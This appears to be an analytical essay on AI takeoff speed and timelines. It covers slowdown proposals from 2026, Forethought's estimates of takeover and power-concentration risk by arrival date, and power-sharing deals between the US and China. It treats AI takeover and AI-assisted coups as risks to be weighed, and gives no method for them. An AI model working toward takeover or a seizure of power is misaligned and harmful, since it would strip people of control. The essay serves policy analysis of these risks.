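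A slow takeoff also keeps the world in a dangerous state for longer. If the chance of a catastrophic war or pandemic were 1 per cent a year until superintelligence could prevent it, a three-year takeoff would carry a risk of about 3 per cent and a six-month takeoff about half a per cent. Forethought's note includes two people's rough estimates of the chance of avoiding such catastrophes over roughly the next century. One estimate is 97 per cent if AI research is automated in 2027 and 95 per cent if it is automated in 2045. The other falls from 98.5 to 95.5 per cent. These estimates compare dates rather than takeoff speeds, and one of the estimators says the effect makes no big difference to the overall calculation.

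A slower takeoff may also change the annual risk, since it gives governments more time to build defences and negotiate. Forethought suspects that the relationship between takeoff speed and the risk of war is nonlinear. In a very fast takeoff, one side might win before its rival considered fighting, and in a very slow one, countries would have time to negotiate treaties. The risk of war could therefore be greatest at intermediate speeds, when a country has enough time to see that it is losing but not enough to reach a settlement. If so, slightly slowing a very fast takeoff might increase the risk.

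### Slowing takeoff instead of preparing for a fast one

If time is scarce in a fast takeoff, people could try to slow takeoff down instead of preparing for a fast one. A successful slowdown would help with every challenge, including those nobody has thought of, whereas most preparations help with only one or two. But a slowdown needs the cooperation of the companies and governments that have the most to gain from speed, while a ministry can stockpile protective equipment without their agreement.

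One way to get more time is to have a secure lead. A developer far ahead of its rivals can use part of its lead for testing and consultation and still finish first. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks this won't give the United States enough time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland says he believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that.

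ChinaTalk argues that a slowdown by American companies would shrink their lead over Chinese companies by less than the length of the delay, because Chinese companies learn so much from American ones. They train on the output of American models and save money by copying methods that have already worked. American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones, which by one estimate should give them a lead of 13 months, but copying closes about half of that gap. If American progress slowed, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so they would slow down as well. ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions on American companies would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

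That is a good argument for slowing by some months, but not for anything close to the many years Lifland wants. A large lead also has a drawback for non-alignment challenges, because the further ahead one company or country is, the more easily it could use its AI to seize power.

Regulation could slow several companies at once, so that none had to give up its position to the others. Governments might cap the computing power used for AI research, block new models until their safety improved, or require a waiting period before a company used a new model to develop the next one. Lifland prefers the cap to blocking models case by case, which he expects to involve contested judgements because the science of risk assessment is still poor.

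Developers could also pause once AI was about as capable as human researchers. People could then use a large supply of AI labour, which they could still check, on alignment and other problems before building anything stronger. Such a pause would be difficult to agree on, because any company that carried on would pull ahead faster than ever. Lifland therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

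### Trading time now for time later

The remaining option is to start takeoff earlier so that it lasts longer. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* presents the strongest case for this view, which many people at OpenAI hold, without fully endorsing it. Holding back lets unused computing power build up, while using chips as they arrive lets progress start sooner and come in smaller steps. There are also only a few leading companies now, so it should be easier for them to agree to slow down during the dangerous part.

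For the trade to pay, a month during takeoff must be worth more than a month before it. The essay gives several reasons why it might be. Safety researchers can experiment on powerful systems instead of guessing what they will be like. Governments mostly regulate in response to things that have happened, and ordinary people learn to live with AI by using it. A simple test follows from this:

*value of a month during takeoff ÷ value of a month before it > months given up before ÷ months gained during*

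One reader of the essay guessed that a six-month pause today would shorten the later, more advanced period by about three months, because chips would keep improving during the pause. On those figures, the pause gains two months for each month it loses, so it is a mistake if later months are more than twice as valuable as current ones. Another reader thought later months were ten times as valuable for alignment research, in which case the pause would gain six months and lose the equivalent of thirty.

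Neither reader based these numbers on data, and the second figure would vary by challenge. It may be fair for rules about autonomous police, which lawmakers can write much better once they have seen some. It is probably too high for agreements to share power, since the parties have to make them before they know who is ahead. For those agreements, a month before takeoff could be the more valuable one.

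The most serious objection is that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff. A reader of the essay pointed out that speed depends mostly on the technology, while companies have more control over when takeoff starts. If they hurry and the software loop turns out to be strong, they will have lost time to prepare without getting a slower takeoff. Whether early takeoffs are slower depends on how much progress relies on computing power, which is unsettled.

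A different reader answered with a hypothetical calculation involving two equally likely worlds. In the first, a fast takeoff is feasible and alignment is hard, so people's chance of survival is 1 per cent if companies hold back and zero if they hurry. In the second, unused computing power is the main danger, and hurrying raises the chance from 5 to 50 per cent. On average, people have a 25 per cent chance if companies hurry and a 3 per cent chance if they hold back. The result depends on assuming that caution would achieve almost nothing in the first world. If caution gave people a 45 per cent chance there, the average would be the same under both policies.

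One reader suggested that governments could instead prevent a build-up of unused chips by slowing chip production. The supply chain is fragile and spans several countries, so a few of them could hold production back. Another reader expected governments to distrust the whole argument, since it implies that the safe policy is the one AI companies already want. The argument could still be right, but this is a good reason to want evidence from someone who wouldn't profit from the policy.

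### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,171 of them eventually signed. It warned that automated AI research might accelerate progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

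Amodei went further in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thought even "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent the time on alignment. He also wanted time for the public to debate how society should use AI. By comparison, Illinois will have taken about two years to get from its first AI safety bill to its first audits. His plan had three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company, coordination among democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian ones.

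By December, the first step had progressed the furthest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) said that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had also agreed to some form of them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September, advocates similar steps but is voluntary. The United States and China had also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful in a crisis but does not slow development.

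The second essay appeared on 30 November and proposed five elements for a law, including mandatory testing and a limit on how quickly companies can use new models to build their successors. Anthropic was also delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. According to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, Amodei promised to extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January. In the meantime, the company was moving technical staff to safety and security work, although smaller research projects continued.

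Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much time some of these measures would buy.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model for AI research | Proposed for legislation | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Wait 14 days | Anthropic is trying it as an experiment | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks respectively, if it continues throughout takeoff |
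| Delay one main training run by 6 weeks | Under way at Anthropic | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities, probably a slight underestimate |

These are medians from very wide ranges, and the first row relies on the generous assumption that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The waiting periods would delay the later milestone more than the earlier one. The difference suggests that the 60-to-90-day rule would lengthen takeoff itself by roughly one and a half to three months, and by the argument of the previous section, extra months during takeoff are the valuable ones. The training delay adds so little time because research continues while the company waits.

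Even the proposed law would provide less than six months, compared with Amodei's year or two, and Anthropic's 14-day wait would provide about a month at most. Amodei says a regulator should be able to lengthen the waiting period substantially, so the law could become stronger later. But he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and people would lose its benefits.

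Critics want Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei to go further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front, which it hopes will raise safety standards across the industry, also makes everyone else go faster. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

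While this debate went on, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz noted new models from OpenAI and Google in *AI #195*. These announcements don't by themselves mean that pacing has failed, because Amodei said from the start that progress would still seem fast. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models that did not meet its standards. But as ChinaTalk points out, holding back a release does not slow improvement in a company's own models.

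Congress had not passed any of this into law by December. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes federal AI legislation as largely stalled. Democrats will take control of both houses in January 2027, and their leaders have called for a bill, but President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. Until a law passes, the length of any slowdown will depend on what each company is willing to do under competitive pressure.

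## How the value of the work depends on when advanced AI arrives

If takeoff starts soon, society will be badly prepared for it, so work on preparation is needed more. But the people doing this work will have little time, and each hour they put in may achieve less.

Mia Taylor, who wrote Forethought's note on short timelines with Will MacAskill, gives rough figures that help illustrate how this can happen. If takeoff leaves the United States dominant over other countries, she puts the chance of a coup there at about 22 per cent if full automation of AI research comes by 2027, and at 7 per cent if it comes by 2045. Suppose a group of lawyers designs safeguards against such a coup. If the safeguards removed a tenth of the risk in either case, they would prevent 2.2 percentage points of it in the early case and 0.7 in the late one. But by 2027 the lawyers might finish only a draft, whereas by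 2045 a legislature could have passed it and courts could have tested it. If the draft removes only a fiftieth of the early risk, it prevents 0.44 points, which is less than the 0.7 prevented in the late case. The lawyers' work would then do more good if automation came later, even though the risk of a coup would be lower.

People who want to concentrate on short timelines usually argue that takeover is more likely if advanced AI arrives soon, and that fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. Forethought accepts both points but thinks the argument leaves out too much. It published the note in January 2026 as rough work for discussion and warned that it had less confidence than usual in the methods and conclusions.

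### Three dates for automated AI research

The note compares three scenarios, which differ in the date of full automation of AI research.

| | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2035 | By the end of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Very likely one of today's leading American companies | Probably an American company or government project, though perhaps a new one; China has a substantial chance | The United States and China are about equally likely |
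| AI in society | Few governments or industries outside software use it heavily | People have had a decade to get used to systems at least as good as those of early 2026 | AI has been part of the economy and daily life for a long time |
| Takeoff | Rapid, and driven mostly by software | Probably slower | Probably slower still |
| People working on AI safety | They have plenty of money but too little time to spend most of it | They have had eight more years to build organisations | They have had eighteen more years to learn and save, but may find few good uses for the money |

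Forethought expects the later takeoffs to be slower for the reasons given earlier, which depend on how heavily AI progress relies on new hardware. The dates are reference points for comparing leverage, and the note does not cover how likely each one is.

The earliest scenario leaves less time for work than it did when the note came out in January 2026. The end of 2027 was 23 months away then, and about a year away by December 2026. A project that takes eighteen months, roughly the time between the signing of the Illinois AI safety law and its first audits, would have fitted into that scenario at publication but no longer does.

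### Preventing takeover and improving what follows

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) approximates the expected value of the future as Surviving multiplied by Flourishing. Surviving is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and Flourishing is how good the future is expected to be if people avoid that loss. Raising either one by a tenth of its size therefore raises the total by a tenth.

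The 2026 note applies the same idea to AI takeover. It separates the good that people can do into two parts:

*takeover impact = reduction in the risk of takeover × value of a future without takeover*

*trajectory impact = improvement in the value of a future without takeover × chance of avoiding takeover*

Values run from 0, for a future in which AI has taken over, to 1, for the best future people could achieve. If people have a 60 per cent chance of avoiding takeover, and the future is worth 0.20 if they do, the expected value is 0.12. Research that raises the chance of avoiding takeover by 2 percentage points adds 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004. A reform that raises the value of a future without takeover by 0.01 adds 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.006. A project that does both adds slightly more than the sum of the two, because it also makes the improved future more likely.

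Success at alignment therefore makes work on other challenges more valuable, and vice versa. Alignment work does the most good if people would use a future without AI takeover well, while work to prevent coups does the most good if people are likely to avoid AI takeover. The arrival date for advanced AI that makes one kind of work most valuable may not be the best for the other.

### Why later dates may favour non-alignment work

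For trajectory impact, Forethought tentatively recommends concentrating on long timelines, such as the 2045 scenario, because the chance of avoiding takeover is probably higher if advanced AI arrives later. Whether people could improve the future more or less at a later date is unclear, so this second consideration doesn't change the recommendation.

More time for research and a slower takeoff should both make survival more likely. Forethought thinks these benefits outweigh the risk that later developers will stop training AI on human writing.

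To see how much this matters, suppose the chances of avoiding takeover are 60, 75 and 85 per cent. These figures are invented because the note gives no estimates.

| Full automation of AI research | Chance of avoiding takeover | What the work must achieve to match the same effort aimed at 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2027 | 60% | 1.42 times as much |
| By 2035 | 75% | 1.13 times as much |
| By 2045 | 85% | The same |

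To be equally valuable, work aimed at the earliest scenario has to improve the future about 1.4 times as much as work aimed at the latest (85 ÷ 60). This handicap is modest, but its size depends on how dangerous someone thinks AI is. An optimist who puts the chances of avoiding takeover at 95, 97 and 98 per cent gets a ratio of only 1.03, even though the risk of takeover is two and a half times as high in the first scenario as in the last. A pessimist who puts them at 10, 40 and 70 per cent gets a ratio of 7. The survival argument is therefore a strong reason for pessimists to favour work aimed at later scenarios, but a very weak one for optimists.

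#### How much people could improve the future

Forethought gives two reasons to expect larger improvements later. One is that researchers could understand the dangers better by then. They have studied some important dangers, including AI-assisted coups and the gradual loss of human influence, in depth only in the last few years, so they could find much better ways to prevent them in another decade or two.

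The other reason is the growth of the effective altruism community, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has long worried about AI. It has historically grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year, and at those rates it would be about 2 to 6 times as large after eight years and about 6 to 56 times as large after eighteen. The highest figure isn't a plausible forecast, and Forethought acknowledges that the movement could fizzle out, lose its money or drift from its values.

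People who worry about AI will probably lose influence over the same period, especially if the leading project is in China. Forethought could not decide which of these effects is larger, and that uncertainty weakens its recommendation. If people have a 60 per cent chance of avoiding takeover in the early scenario, even certain survival later would make the same improvement at most 1.67 times as valuable. The size of the improvement has no such limit and could easily differ by a factor of five in either direction, so the survival advantage is a poor basis for the recommendation while that larger factor is unknown.

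#### What waiting would cost

Trajectory impact also differs from the gain from acting early, because it leaves out how much good people could still do if they waited.

Suppose a set of rules for digital minds would improve the future equally in the 2027 and 2045 scenarios. On the invented survival figures of 60 per cent for 2027 and 85 per cent for 2045, the rules are worth more in the later scenario. But if takeoff comes in 2045, a group that starts work in 2035 might still get 80 per cent of the benefit, so starting now gains only 20 per cent. If takeoff comes in 2027, the group gets nothing unless it starts now. Multiplied by the chance of survival, the value of starting now is 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.17 in the late scenario and 1 × 0.60 = 0.60 in the early one. The early scenario therefore gives the stronger reason to start now, provided the group can finish in time.

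For most work aimed at a distant takeoff, the case for starting today is weaker than the trajectory impact suggests. Work that builds on itself over many years is an exception. Forethought's examples include outreach to school and university students, support for politicians who start in state offices, and helping to build a strong AI safety field in China. None of these is likely to achieve much by 2027, and starting late would greatly reduce their impact even if takeoff came in 2045.

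### What a future without takeover would be worth

The note's appendix estimates how good the future would be by default if people avoid takeover. Takeover impact is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by this value. The appendix doesn't estimate trajectory impact, which depends on how much people could improve that future.

Taylor and MacAskill assume that most of the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible one, and that several kinds of failure in the next century would make such a future very unlikely. They each estimate the chance of avoiding these failures. Each estimate in the table is conditional on people having avoided takeover and succeeded in all the rows above.

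| | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Having enough people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
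| Product as printed | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| Product recomputed | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

A fifth factor covers whatever else a near-best future requires beyond success in all four rows. Neither of them had a firm view on how this factor varies with the date advanced AI arrives, so they set it to 1 throughout.

#### Concentration of power

Extreme concentration means that fewer than 20 people control almost all the world's resources. Both estimates depend on whether one country gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Taylor puts China's chance of gaining one at 10, 30 and 50 per cent in the three scenarios, and the United States' chance at 85, 55 and 35 per cent. She thinks a Chinese advantage would lead to extreme concentration about half the time. She thinks an American one would do so only through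 a coup, and puts the chance of that at 22, 10 and 7 per cent.

For 2027, these figures give a risk of 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24 per cent, nearly four fifths of it from an American coup. For 2045, they give 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.07, or about 27 per cent, nine tenths of it from a Chinese advantage. (Taylor's entry in the table corresponds to a slightly lower risk of 25 per cent.) Although the total risk is similar, safeguards for the American presidency would address most of it in 2027 and only a small part in 2045.

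MacAskill reaches a similar pattern through different reasoning. He expects the chance that any country gains a decisive advantage to fall over time from 90 to 60 per cent, and the chance that the United States wins the race to fall from 95 to 50 per cent. Like Taylor, he puts the risk of extreme concentration at 50 per cent in China and 10 to 20 per cent in the United States.

Taylor's estimates depend heavily on this comparison between the two countries. If a Chinese advantage were no more dangerous than an American one, the estimated chance of avoiding extreme concentration would rise with later arrival, from about 79 to 92 to 94 per cent.

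#### Values and reflection

Taylor's totals are several times as high as MacAskill's, mainly because of the third row. Values are good enough if they would lead people to the right conclusions after careful reflection. MacAskill gives some weight to the possibility that only people already sympathetic to something like utilitarianism would meet this standard. He also thinks a small ruling group is less likely to include anyone who meets it, even if the group has more than 20 members. Taylor worries more about a rushed lock-in of values that are not quite right, which she considers especially likely with short timelines.

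The fourth row covers what can go wrong even when enough people start with good values. They might settle their values too early, suppress an important truth, or fall for ideas that corrupt them. Groups with different values might also fail to make trades that would benefit them all. An open society should help people find better ideas, which favours 2035 in both estimates. But Taylor raised the possibility that AI-made ideas could become so seductive that only a state with tight control over information could keep them out. MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about this row.

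#### The arithmetic and its limits

The note gives the product of Taylor's entries for 2045 as 0.14, but 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.55 × 0.40 is about 0.157. A third factor of 50 per cent instead of 55 would give 0.14, so perhaps she revised an entry without updating the total. The correction lowers her ratio of 2035 to 2045 from 1.93 to about 1.75. MacAskill's ratio rises from 1.58 to 1.62 because his 2045 product is nearer 0.042 than 0.043. A future without takeover is therefore worth about 60 to 75 per cent more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2045 one, rather than the 58 to 93 per cent that the note gives.

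The order stays the same, with 2035 first for both Taylor and MacAskill. The 2035 scenario is worth about 1.3 times as much as the 2027 scenario on Taylor's figures and nearly 1.6 times as much on MacAskill's. Most of that advantage comes from the values and reflection rows, which are the two hardest to estimate. If each had entered the same chances for 2035 as for 2027 in those rows, the advantage would shrink to about 4 per cent for Taylor and 6 per cent for MacAskill. Taylor describes her numbers in both rows as "illegible guesses".

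Taylor and MacAskill warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the earliest scenario first. They initially thought later dates would be better, because short timelines seemed so chaotic, but changed their minds after considering how much influence China might gain. They regard the method as more important than the results, and their figures are too fragile to show which date is best.

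#### Using the estimates for non-alignment work

The appendix does not measure trajectory impact, but its factors can help someone who works on one of them. The value of preventing a seizure of power depends on the chance of avoiding takeover and on the remaining factors, because preventing it matters less if people then ruin the future in another way. The table shows the value of raising the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power by one percentage point, using the invented survival chances of 60, 75 and 85 per cent.

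| Gain, in thousandths of the value of the best future | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Taylor's other factors | 1.7 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| With MacAskill's other factors | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.45 |

Survival is most likely in 2045, but the gain is largest in 2035. A one-point improvement in any of the other three rows is also worth most in 2035, although 2035 and 2045 are almost tied in the values row on MacAskill's figures. Forethought does not make this calculation, which counts against the recommendation to aim non-alignment work at 2045. Work on power concentration aimed at 2027 would have to achieve about 1.6 times as much as work aimed at 2035 to be equally valuable on Taylor's figures, and 1.8 times as much on MacAskill's. That may be possible, since a one-point reduction is probably easier when the risk of an American coup is 22 per cent than when it is 10 per cent.

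### Arguments for concentrating on early dates

Effort aimed at an early takeoff could achieve more because fewer people are working on it, those people have more influence over the leading companies, and their plans only have to suit a world much like today's.

When a field is smaller, each person in it can take on a more important task. If each doubling of the field adds the same value, an extra researcher achieves twice as much when the field is half the size. At the growth rates above, the field would be 2 to 6 times as large in 2035 as in 2027, so an extra researcher would achieve 2 to 6 times as much in the earlier scenario. This would more than offset the handicap of a factor of 1.4.

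But growth is also a reason to focus on later dates, because it gives people more resources to use. This cancels the argument from neglect for someone whose resources grow as fast as the field. A donor with one per cent of the field's money who invests it well may still have one per cent in 2035. A researcher's working hours don't grow, so her share of the field's work shrinks as others join. Neglect is therefore a better reason for researchers than for donors to concentrate on early scenarios.

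Trevor Levin puts numbers on the overall effect in *Timelines to what?*, published on the Substack of Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation. Compared with a world where advanced AI arrives between 2029 and 2036, he assumes that work has three times as much leverage if it arrives before 2029 and a third as much if it arrives after 2036, a ninefold difference between the earliest and latest cases. Levin took the multipliers from an internal survey in 2024 that asked a slightly different question, and says they may be totally wrong.

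If a ninefold advantage applied to non-alignment work, it would outweigh the survival argument unless takeover seemed almost certain in the early scenario. But Levin's multipliers are for efforts to reduce AI risks in general, so they can't be applied without adjustment to work whose value depends on other people preventing takeover.

#### How much the world will have changed

People planning for an early takeoff can focus on specific companies, technologies and politicians, but these may no longer be the ones that matter if takeoff comes later. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) describes how different things might be by 2035. The United States would be in the presidential term after next. Today's leading AI companies might have collapsed with a financial bubble, and export controls might have pushed China into building its own strong chip industry. Unemployment could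 be above 10 per cent, which would change what voters want from governments. Nine years before Ord's paper, nobody had yet built the kind of model that today's chatbots run on.

Levin adds that research aimed at a distant takeoff is less valuable for two reasons. More people will be working on the problem by then, and anyone who studies it now has to guess what the situation will be. A confidentiality agreement between today's AI companies and the current White House could be useless in 2045. A constitutional rule about who may command automated police would probably stay useful longer, since it doesn't depend on which company makes them.

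Changes could also remove obstacles. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord advises people who take long timelines seriously to stay open to approaches that wouldn't work today. A government that rejects AI regulation in 2026 may have a very different successor. Familiarity with current conditions is most useful when someone can already see a workable plan, and least useful when those conditions are the obstacle.

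#### Why higher risk cuts both ways

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied to *Broad Timelines* that most people should concentrate on short timelines. In addition to the advantage of familiar conditions, he thinks most kinds of work can make more difference in riskier worlds, and that people think more practically about dangers that are close. He acknowledges that much of this depends on his views about risk and which work is best.

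A higher risk of takeover strengthens the case for trying to prevent it, but weakens the case for non-alignment work, because whatever that work achieves is more likely to be lost. Greenblatt finds this objection the most sympathetic: perhaps a large share of effort should go into making the future better, and perhaps that work has more leverage with longer timelines. He disagrees with both claims but is very uncertain. His disagreement with Forethought is thus partly about what kind of work people should do, rather than about any fact about 2027 or 2045.

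A reader of Delaney's *What timelines to act on* complained that lists of considerations like these don't match specific actions to dates. The complaint is fair, because the balance of considerations differs so much between projects. Persuading an AI company to make its models refuse to help with a coup draws on existing contacts and could take effect with the next model, so this work is well suited to an early takeoff. Building trust between American and Chinese experts on digital minds takes years and matters most if China might lead, so it fits a late takeoff better.

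### Different advice for workers and funders

Forethought expects work that reduces takeover risk to have the highest leverage if AI research is automated 2 to 10 years after the note. It recommends that people who can do the work themselves focus on the earlier part of that range, and that funders focus on the later part.

According to the appendix, a future without takeover is worth about 30 to 50 per cent more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. Someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in 2035 would therefore have to reduce it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027 to do as much good. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well manage this, because they already know the field and the people in it, and with so little time there will be too few others like them.

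Short timelines make money harder to use well, because organisations need time to hire and train people. It would be difficult to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before the end of 2027. A funder who has until 2035 can increase spending gradually and support new projects. A slower takeoff may also give funders a long period in which they can pay for controllable AI systems to do research. Once an AI system can do a job, a funder can run as many equally skilled copies as the budget allows, without recruiting each one.

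Forethought suggests that both workers and funders focus on long timelines when addressing non-alignment challenges. It could not tell whether either group's opportunities for trajectory work grow or shrink if advanced AI arrives later, so it based this advice on the chance of survival. For takeover work, by contrast, it had a view on how each group's opportunities change with when advanced AI arrives, and could compare that with the estimates in the appendix.

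The practical difference between labour and money probably matters for non-alignment work too. An employee of a leading AI company who can influence its model specification this year may achieve far more than 1.4 times what she could in 2045, when another company or country may be leading. A student may have almost no influence by 2027 but a great deal by 2045. A foundation that wants to create an academic field on the rights of digital minds has little chance of finishing by 2027, however much it spends, so it has good reason to plan for a later takeoff.

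## What has to be done before acceleration begins

A project is worth starting for a given scenario only if its lead time is shorter than the time left. A project that passes this test belongs before takeoff if people could not do it, or could not do it as well, once takeoff has started.

Work has to be done before acceleration begins if it can be finished in time and can't be left until later. A rule that stops a company's AI from helping its chief executive to seize power meets both conditions. The company could write it within months, and a chief executive who had already seized power would have no reason to allow it. A complete theory of consciousness doesn't meet the first condition if takeoff comes in 2028, because nobody is likely to finish one by then. A formula for dividing up distant galaxies doesn't meet the second, because AI can help to write a better one later.

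The time left also varies between projects. Countries will lose interest in sharing power once one of them is clearly ahead, which could happen before takeoff starts. Staff at AI companies can threaten to leave only until AI can do their jobs. Companies may not mine asteroids until late in takeoff, but governments could settle the rules for it much sooner.

### The chance of finishing too late

Nobody knows when takeoff will start, so nobody knows how much time is left. The simplest correction is to multiply what a project would be worth by the chance that it finishes in time:

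*value of starting now = value if finished in time × chance of finishing in time*

Toby Ord applies this to writing a book. He allows about five years to plan it, find a publisher, write it, wait for publication and give readers a year or more to act on it. He puts the chance that transformative AI arrives within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80 per cent of the value it would have without a deadline. He once hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he feared AI might come too soon, but there turned out to be enough time.

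Ord also gives a 10 per cent chance that transformative AI arrives within three years, or a little under 2 per cent per six months if spread evenly. On this distribution, a six-month project keeps about 98 per cent of its value and a five-year project keeps 80 per cent, so the longer one is better if it would do at least 1.23 times as much good. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it remains the best about half the time after this correction, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next.

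The discount can easily be larger. Ord forecasts AI powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned, which probably comes somewhat later than full automation of AI research. Ryan Greenblatt gives full automation roughly a 25 per cent chance of arriving within two and a half years and a 50 per cent chance within five. On his figures, the six-month project keeps about 95 per cent of its value and the five-year project only half, so the longer one has to do 1.9 times as much good to be worth as much.

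The formula also assumes that the work would do equal good whenever AI arrived. If it would instead do three times as much good in the early scenarios, the advantage Trevor Levin assumed for work on AI risk in general, Ord's book would lose more of its value, because it would miss those scenarios. Its value would be 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 without a deadline and 0.8 with one, so it would keep 57 per cent of its value rather than 80 per cent.

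### Sharing power before anyone is ahead

Some agreements are possible only while the parties don't know who will win the race to superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a country with a 20 per cent chance of winning, where the winner will control everything. The country could instead accept a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources. The average outcome is the same, but the gamble leaves it with nothing four times out of five. Most governments would prefer the guarantee, because a fifth of everything that superintelligence could produce would be far more than they have today. A rival with an 80 per cent chance of winning has a similar reason to accept a guaranteed 80 per cent.

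Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) puts numbers on the gain. Two countries control 10 units of resources each. If they race, the winner ends up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. The paper assumes that governments care about orders of magnitude, so that growing from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as growing from 1,000 to 10,000. The race is then as good for a country as this guaranteed number of units:

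*value of racing = 10,000^(chance of winning)*

At even odds, the race is worth 100 units to each country, while an equal split would give each 5,000. The table shows the same calculation for other odds.

| Favourite's chance of winning | Least the favourite would accept | Least the other country would accept | Most the other country could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,900 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 8,415 |
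| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,690 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 880 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 1 | 0 |

The government more likely to win would accept an equal split until its chance of winning reached about 92 per cent. After that it would insist on more than half, and once it was certain to win it would have no reason to offer anything. Both governments therefore gain by signing an agreement before they learn which of them is ahead.

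By the same arithmetic, talks could fail if each government believed it had a 95 per cent chance of winning, because each would demand at least 6,310 of the 10,000 units. A leader who valued every extra unit equally would see no difference between a guaranteed fifth and a one-in-five chance of everything, so the argument can persuade only leaders who fear total defeat more than they want total victory.

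Even a country that is confident of winning the AI race might want a deal, because a rival that is falling behind may attack while it still can. For this reason, LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, argues in a commentary that the United States and China would both probably be better off if they called off the race and obtained transformative AI at the same time.

#### Making the promise hold

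A country that is about to win has a strong reason to break its promise, and the threat of sanctions won't deter it if nobody can enforce them afterwards. Forethought suggests that the two countries could grow in step, with each ready to retaliate if the other grew too fast. The arms control treaties SALT and START worked roughly like this, with satellites and inspectors to check compliance. The method fails if one side can build something decisive in secret.

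A deal could also be temporary. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know what the continent's resources would be worth. But if one country is much stronger by the time of the review, it will dictate the new terms, and the parties may race to strengthen their positions as the date approaches.

Or the countries could rely on AI to enforce the deal. Each could install a system that would damage its own side if that side cheated, or they could jointly build a military force that neither controlled. They would need to trust systems that nobody had tested in that role, and each would struggle to verify what the other's system would do. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some combination would work. It calls deals between major powers the most promising kind of early agreement but the least tractable.

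In his governance list for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden proposed a weaker measure, which he called "dubiously enforceable promises". The US Congress could pass a law promising never to use powerful AI to violate another country's sovereignty, whether by force or by superhuman persuasion. A future president could ignore the law, but Finnveden thinks it would still make good behaviour somewhat more likely, and Congress could pass it without negotiating with anyone abroad.

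Readers of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a short summary of Forethought's paper, suggested two alternatives to such deals. One wanted the United States and China to jointly build a single superintelligence aligned with what is good, which would also solve the enforcement problem. Another replied that if the two countries trusted each other that much, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad agreement on how to do it safely.

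#### What the two governments have agreed

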